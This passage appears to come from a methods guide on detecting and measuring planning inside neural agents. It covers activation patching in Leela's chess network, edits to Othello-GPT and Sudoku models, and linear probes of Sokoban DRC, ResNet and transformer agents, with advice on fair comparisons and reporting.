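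They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right move. A fall from 90% to 50% lowers the log odds by about 2.2, and a fall from 2% to 0.2% lowers them by about 2.3, so this measure can show an effect even if the move was already unlikely.

Patching the square where the third move of the line lands had an unusually large effect, as did patching the first move's landing square and the square where the corrupted position differed. For comparison, the researchers averaged the effect of patching the most important other square in each puzzle. Even with this demanding baseline, the average was much smaller.

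The squares involved in the second move, the opponent's reply, did not matter as much, and neither did the squares that the pieces leave. Jenner and colleagues do not know why. We might expect a network that followed the line one move at a time to depend on the second move too. The result therefore shows that some information about the future matters, but not how the network computes it.

Cruz extended the patching to longer lines. The landing square of the fifth move had a noticeable effect in most sets of puzzles with lines that long, and the seventh move seemed to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. The results depended strongly on the type of puzzle. The most important attention head in one set mattered less in the others, so an average over all puzzles could hide several different mechanisms.

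Patching can also help explain failures. On some puzzles, Leela's network finds the right move in an intermediate layer but then drops it. Sandmann and colleagues asked whether the look-ahead had failed or been overridden. The right move keeps some probability in the output, and if look-ahead is responsible for that probability, patching the squares of future moves should reduce it further. They conclude that learned priors override the look-ahead, so a network can use information about future moves and still play a different move.

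Patching replaces all 768 numbers at a square, including many that have nothing to do with future moves. The large effects therefore show that these squares matter, but not that the network uses exactly what the probe reads there. Where a linear probe exists, a researcher can patch only the part along its direction:

g' = g + [w · (g_other − g)] w / ‖w‖²

Here g_other is the activation from the other input. The probe's score becomes its score on that input, and the part of the activation perpendicular to w stays the same.

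### Changing the board inside Othello-GPT

Researchers have also tested whether Othello-GPT uses the board that probes decode from its activations. Li and colleagues changed the activations until their probe read one disc differently. The model then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This also worked for boards that cannot occur in a real game, so memorised move sequences can't easily explain the result. Nanda and colleagues later changed the model's predictions in a similar way by adding their linear probes' vectors to its activations.

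These edits show that the model uses its representation of the current board. They give no evidence about whether it plans, since a move's legality depends only on the current position and whose turn it is.

A smaller experiment on the Sudoku transformer shows that an edit can change only part of a decision. In one puzzle, the model was almost certain to put an 8 in row 2, column 6. The researcher subtracted the vector for "8 is still possible in row 2" after layer 4. The model then gave the 8 only a tiny probability, but it was still most likely to fill the same square, now with other digits. The model may choose the square and the digit by partly separate mechanisms.

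### How an intervention can mislead

A common problem is that large edit vectors can push activations far outside their normal range, where the network may respond in ways that have no role in ordinary play. The researcher can compare the length of the edit with the typical distance between activations at the same square in different games, and report results for several values of α. An effect that appears only at extreme values of α is weak evidence that the agent uses what the probe reads.

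An edit may also damage the agent in a way that happens to produce the desired behaviour, as some of the random vectors probably did on the two-route levels. Adding the same probe vector at a square that should not matter is another useful control. If the agent still changes its route, the edit is not acting through the plan at the intended square.

The probe's vector may also include a feature that the agent doesn't use but that correlates with one it does. Suppose a probe gives two channels a weight of 1 each, but only the first affects the agent's moves. The smallest edit that raises the probe's score by 10 raises each channel by 5. The agent may follow the edit because of the first channel, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that it uses both. Editing each channel separately would show that only the first affects the agent's moves. The combined edit also gives weaker control over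 the agent, because half of it goes to a channel that has no effect.

An edit can also fail even if the agent uses the information. The DRC(3,3) agent holds its plan in all three layers, so if the researcher changes the plan in one, the other two may restore it. Or the edit may come at the wrong tick or conflict with the plan at neighbouring squares. Before concluding that the agent ignores the information, the researcher should edit a whole stretch of the route in several layers at once.

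## Follow the plan through ticks, layers and steps, and compare agents

A probe score describes the agent's plan at one point in its computation, and the plan may be better one layer or one move later. An agent that seems to plan badly may only have done less computation, so researchers comparing agents need to know how much each had done when they probed it.

### Three ways for a plan to improve

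A plan can improve across layers, across ticks on the same observation, and across environment steps, but few architectures allow all three.

| Agent | Layers per pass | Passes per step | Can build on computation from earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 3 | 3 | yes |
| DRC(1,1) | 1 | 1 | yes |
| ResNet with 24 blocks | 24 blocks | 1 | no |
| Transformer that reads only the current board | all its layers | 1 | no |
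| Transformer with a cache | all its layers | 1 per token | only in higher layers |

If an agent carries no state between steps, its decoded plan can still change because the board changes, but it should not improve merely because time has passed. Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed this in 2024 for their ResNet, whose decoded box plan improved over the first four of its nine blocks but not over environment steps.

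A plan carried over from earlier steps can also be out of date. Bush and colleagues removed a wall in the middle of a level, which opened a shorter route for one of the boxes. In three of their five examples, the DRC(3,3) agent's decoded plan switched to the new route, and in the other two it kept the old one. A stateless agent would plan as if the wall had never been there. To confirm that the carried state explains why the agent kept the old route, a researcher could start a new episode from the changed board and check whether the agent finds the shorter route.

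### Count sequential operations

"Layer 3" of one agent and "tick 3" of another can be very different amounts of computation. In a DRC(D,N) agent, the activations of layer d at tick n come after

k = (n − 1) D + d

layer passes since the observation arrived. At the end of tick 3, a DRC(3,3) agent has made nine passes and a DRC(1,9) agent only three. The third block of Bush and colleagues' ResNet comes after six convolutions, because each block contains two.

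For an agent with carried state, a second count is useful, the number of passes since the episode began. At environment step t, counting from 1, it is

K = (t − 1) D N + k

At the end of its fifth step, a DRC(3,3) agent has had nine passes to take in the latest change to the board (k = 9), but up to 45 to work on the level (K = 45). A stateless agent keeps nothing from earlier steps, so only k matters.

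The operations are not equivalent. A ConvLSTM pass or an attention step can use information from the whole board, while a convolution in the ResNet uses information only from neighbouring squares. Each transformer layer counts as two operations, attention and a small network. Wider layers also do more work per operation. Anokhin and colleagues therefore separate the number of sequential stages from the parallel work in each stage. A comparison should report both, along with the kind of operation.

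### Hold the agent still

Making a DRC agent stand still is the easiest way to give it more computation without changing anything else. Bush and colleagues did this for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave their DRC(3,3) agent 15 extra ticks, or 45 layer passes, per episode. After every tick, they decoded the plan from the last layer with 1x1 probes. Macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks for both agent approach direction and box push direction, and it also rose in the other two layers.

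The agent does not move during this time, so the correct labels stay the same and the rise cannot come from the task getting easier. The labels record what the agent does afterwards, so a higher score means the decoded plan is closer to the agent's eventual route, which may be a bad one. Macro F1 would also rise if the agent gradually settled on a push that lost the level.

The probes may also suit some ticks better than others. Bush and colleagues trained their main probes on activations from the third tick of each step. If they used the same probes here, the first two ticks could score lower because the agent encodes its plan a little differently there. Comparing only the third tick of each step would avoid the problem.

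Taufeeque and colleagues also measured the plan's length by adding up the lengths of the unbroken chains of decoded arrows that start at boxes. Both length and F1 increased with thinking time in their DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1) agents. The DRC(1,1) agent's F1 was lower, at about 60% against 84%. However, it makes one pass per step while the DRC(3,3) agent makes nine, so its lower F1 could be due to a poorer method of planning or to less time to plan.

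Bush and colleagues also tested whether longer plans need more computation. They used 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths. As in the corridor levels from their editing experiments, the obvious first push blocks the way to the far end. The last column below follows from the nine passes that a DRC(3,3) agent makes per step.

| Corridor length | Still steps needed to solve at least half the levels | Layer passes before the first free move |
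|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 9 |
| 6 | 1 | 18 |
| 10 | 2 | 27 |
| 14 | 3 | 36 |

(The paper's text once gives the second length as 4, evidently a slip, since its levels have no corridor of that length.)

The agent needs about nine more passes for every four extra squares, or roughly two per square. This estimate is coarse because the agent gets its passes nine at a time. In the levels that Bush and colleagues visualised, the decoded path grew backwards from the far end of the corridor, and the agent abandoned the fatal push once the path reached the entrance. This is better evidence of planning than the rise in macro F1 alone, because it connects the distance, the time and the change in behaviour.

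### Follow the plan while the agent moves

During normal play, the board changes and less of the level remains to be solved. A rising score may therefore mean that the plan is improving or that less of it is left to predict.

Taufeeque and colleagues allowed for this when they studied pacing, in which the DRC agent walks in circles. They compared each step in a cycle with a step from another episode at the same point in time. On hard levels, the F1 of the decoded box plan rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and by 0.60 points otherwise. The plan also grew faster during cycles, by 2.03 squares per step compared with 1.37 otherwise.

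But the plans were much worse when the cycles began, with an F1 of 51.1% against 68.1% at the comparison steps. A poor plan has more room to improve, which could explain some of the difference in speed. Matching the steps by starting F1 as well as by time would test this.

### Shallow agents that catch up

Anokhin and colleagues used probes to compare recurrent agents of different depths. They chose four layouts that used similar amounts of computation per step: one layer of 15 parallel experts, two layers of eight, four layers of four, and eight layers of two. All the agents carried state forward and made one pass through their layers per step. For each layout, they trained three agents and kept the best.

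They trained 3x3 probes on the final residual representation, the output of the last layer, to predict the agent's direction of movement at each square. A probe marked a direction only if that direction's score was above a threshold. For example, if the agent will enter 40 squares and the probe marks 30, 28 of them correctly, precision is 93% and recall is 70%.

A lower threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, so recall can be compared between agents only when their precision is similar. The researchers set one threshold for each agent so that precision over the first 20 steps was about 93%. They tested the probes on the 906 of 1,000 levels that all four agents solved.

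The two-layer agent started with lower recall than the four-layer agent but caught up over the next few steps. The one-layer agent also started behind the eight-layer agent, but only partly caught up. Anokhin and colleagues consider this consistent with shallow agents spreading their planning over several steps.

Counting passes makes the result easier to interpret. After three steps, the two-layer agent has made six passes and the four-layer agent twelve, and the gap widens with each step. The two-layer agent can therefore catch up only if further passes stop helping the four-layer agent much.

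The choice of levels favours this result, though, because the 906 exclude any level where an incomplete early plan caused the two-layer agent to make a fatal push. Such levels cannot be very common, since the two agents' overall solve rates are almost identical. The thresholds also match the agents' precision only on average over 20 steps, so precision may have differed at the first step, where the gap in recall was largest. With one probed agent per layout, it is unclear how much the curves would vary between training runs.

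Anokhin and colleagues did not probe their stateless agents, so it is unknown whether a deep stateless agent starts with as complete a plan as a recurrent agent reaches after several steps. One could test this by probing their sixteen-layer stateless agent with the large budget and their one-layer agent with carried state and the medium budget, since both solved about 93% of test levels. Taufeeque and colleagues' ResNet provides part of the missing comparison, but it differs from their DRC agents in much more than carried state.

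### Follow the plan through training

Bush and colleagues also followed the plan during training, saving their DRC(3,3) agent every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. For each saved version, they trained new 1x1 probes and counted how many of 1,000 medium levels the agent failed normally but solved after standing still for five steps. Versions with higher probe scores also solved more of these additional levels, whichever layer the researchers probed.

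This shows that the decodable plan and the benefit from extra time develop in the same period of training. If the agent had benefited from thinking time long before a probe could find any plan, the plan would be an unlikely explanation for the benefit. The correlation doesn't establish whether one causes the other, because almost everything about an agent improves early in training and two unrelated abilities could also rise together. The 50 versions come from one training run, so they are not independent. The labels also change during training, because a better agent wanders less and its moves may be easier to predict.

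The same paper makes a closer comparison using how much macro F1 improves from the first to the fifteenth thinking tick. Versions whose plans improved more also gained more levels. This measure excludes plans that are readable but do not develop, though the result is still a correlation within one run. It would be more convincing to train several agents and check whether the two abilities appear together in each, even if the timing differs between agents.

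The count of extra levels is also flawed because it includes levels that the agent solves only with thinking time but does not subtract levels that it solves only without it. Even if waiting only changed the agent's moves at random, some failures would turn into successes and the count would be positive.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their agent for two billion steps and found that most of the benefit from extra thinking time appeared within the first 70 million. This benefit grew slightly until about 200 million steps, then held steady on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. They speculate that the agent gets better at deciding when to think, so forced waiting adds less. A small benefit from waiting can therefore mean either that an agent cannot plan or that it already takes the time it needs.

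### Forecast different kinds of agent

*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* compares a wider range of agents. Chung, Niekum and Krueger trained two agents, MuZero and Thinker, that plan explicitly with a learned model of the game. MuZero follows a fixed search procedure, while Thinker learns how to use its model. They also trained a DRC(3,3) agent, which they call implicitly planning, and IMPALA, a convolutional agent without memory, which they call non-planning. All four agents trained for 25 million steps.

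A separate network then predicted an agent's next five actions, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. After training on 50,000 examples, the network was correct 40% of the time for MuZero when it received only the current board and action. Accuracy rose to 87% when it also received the line of play that MuZero's search had visited most. Thinker's plans helped by a similar amount. DRC's and IMPALA's activations helped only moderately.

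MuZero's search produces an explicit list of actions, which the forecasting network can largely copy. To use DRC's activations, the network first has to learn how the agent encodes its plan. The experiment therefore measures how easily this network can use each agent's inner state, and the difference does not mean that MuZero plans more than DRC.

The moderate gain for IMPALA is also hard to interpret. Chung, Niekum and Krueger suggest that the agent's activations may contain plans, or may just describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from. They call the agent "non-planning" based on how such agents behave and its lack of a search procedure, not on an examination of its activations. Bush and colleagues later found a readable plan in a ResNet, another convolutional agent without memory, so the name may be wrong.

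In a second task, the forecasters predicted whether the agent would stand within five steps on a random empty square that the researchers had painted blue. The colour had no effect on the game. DRC's activations did not improve these predictions. The researchers suggest that the agent ignores the colour because it does not affect the reward. The forecasting network's design may also contribute. It reduces each grid of activations to 128 numbers before combining it with the board, which could lose the location of the path. A 1x1 probe would read that information directly at the blue square.

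For DRC and IMPALA, running the agent in a learned copy of the game gave better forecasts than reading its activations, and better even than reading the explicit planners' plans. However, when the researchers made the copy inaccurate, action forecasts from these simulations generally worsened more than those from explicit plans. Simulation can therefore predict an agent better, but it does not show whether the agent had already worked out its route.

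### Make the comparison fair

Taufeeque and colleagues' box push probes scored almost the same on the DRC(3,3) agent and the ResNet, but the two tests differed in several ways. They used different levels, and the DRC probe left out the first five steps of each episode. The DRC probe also read 192 numbers per square, while the ResNet probe read 1,024, from all blocks at once. When the researchers probed the ResNet's blocks separately, the best F1 fell from 84.5% to 63.9%. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence about which agent has the more explicit plan.

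A fair comparison uses the same levels and agents that solve similar shares of them. Training time is a poor way to match agents. The DRC(3,3) agent after 500 million steps and the ResNet after two billion both solved 97.9% of unfiltered levels, but they solved 66.6% and 59.4% of medium levels, respectively. Earlier versions match better, with the DRC(3,3) agent after 100 million steps and the ResNet after one billion both solving 95.4% of unfiltered levels, and 47.9% and 50.0% of medium levels, respectively.

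The researcher then records each agent's own games and computes its labels from them. Using one agent's route as the label for another would count a different but equally good plan as an error. The first board of each level is the best place to begin, because all the agents receive the same observation and none carries state from earlier moves. Results for the levels that all the agents solve leave out the failures, so it is useful to report results for the full set as well.

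Probe capacity is harder to equalise, because a probe on a wider layer has more weights. The researcher can use principal component analysis, fitted on the training levels only, to reduce every agent's activations to 32 numbers per square. This keeps the directions in which the activations vary most. The plan may lie in directions with little variation, so the researcher should also try other sizes and the full width. If the wider agent scores higher only at full width, its advantage may come from the larger probe.

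For each agent, the researcher chooses the layer, and the tick if there is one, on validation levels and reports the score on test levels. This matters more when one agent offers many more places to probe than another. The last step is to subtract the score of the agent's own control, such as an untrained copy with the same width:

gain = F − C

F is the probe's macro F1 on the trained agent, and C is its macro F1 on the control. The gain, F − C, can be misleading when the controls differ a lot. An agent with F = 0.90 and C = 0.50 gains 0.40, which is 80% of the possible improvement. Another with F = 0.80 and C = 0.30 gains 0.50, but that is only 71% of the possible improvement. The two measures rank these agents differently, so the results should include both F and C.

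### A DRC, a ResNet and a transformer

Suppose a researcher wants to compare a DRC(3,3) agent, a 24-block ResNet and a hypothetical 12-layer transformer that has one token per square and reads only the current board.

| | DRC(3,3) | ResNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places to probe per step | 9 | 24 | 12 |
| Operations before the first move | 9 ConvLSTM passes | 48 convolutions | 12 attention steps and 12 small networks |
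| Place reached after six operations | layer 3, tick 2 | block 3 | layer 3 |
| Channels per square | 32 | 32 | 256 |
| Probe weights at full width | 160 | 160 | 1,280 |
| Probe weights after reduction to 32 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Extra operations from five still steps | 45 | none that build on earlier ones | none that build on earlier ones |

The researcher first matches the agents' solve rates on unfiltered and medium levels, then trains a probe at every place in the table's first row and an identical probe on each untrained copy. Plotting the gain on the first board against the number of operations shows how quickly each agent develops its plan. After six operations, the transformer may be ahead only because attention has already connected distant squares. The researcher therefore also compares the agents' plans when they choose their first move, which happens after 9, 48 or 24 operations,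 depending on the agent.

The next test is to hold the agents still for five steps. By the end, the DRC has made 45 passes, close to the ResNet's 48 convolutions. If the DRC's plan starts out worse than the ResNet's and ends up equally good, the extra sequential computation probably explains most of the improvement. The ResNet's and transformer's activations should not change during these steps. If they do, the researcher has overlooked some carried state or a change in the observation.

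Finally, the agents play normally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the DRC's macro F1 rises from 0.60 at the first move to 0.80 at the sixth, while the ResNet's rises from 0.70 to 0.75. The ResNet cannot build on its earlier computation, so its rise of 0.05 roughly measures how much easier the labels have become. That leaves about 0.15 of the DRC's rise to attribute to carried state. This estimate is approximate because the agents have moved to different boards by then. Resetting the DRC's state just before the sixth move would be a further check.

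### What to report

A published comparison should state:

- which levels the agents played, how many each solved, and what happened to unsolved levels in the analysis;
- how long each agent trained, and how many separately trained agents the researchers probed;
- what each agent carries between steps, and whether it was moving or standing still;
- the exact tensor, layer, tick and environment step, with the number and kind of sequential operations before it;
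- the definition of the labels and how common each class was for each agent;
- the probe's inputs, number of weights and training data, and how the researchers chose the layer and any threshold;
- the score on the trained agent, the score on each control and the gain, with confidence intervals based on whole levels.
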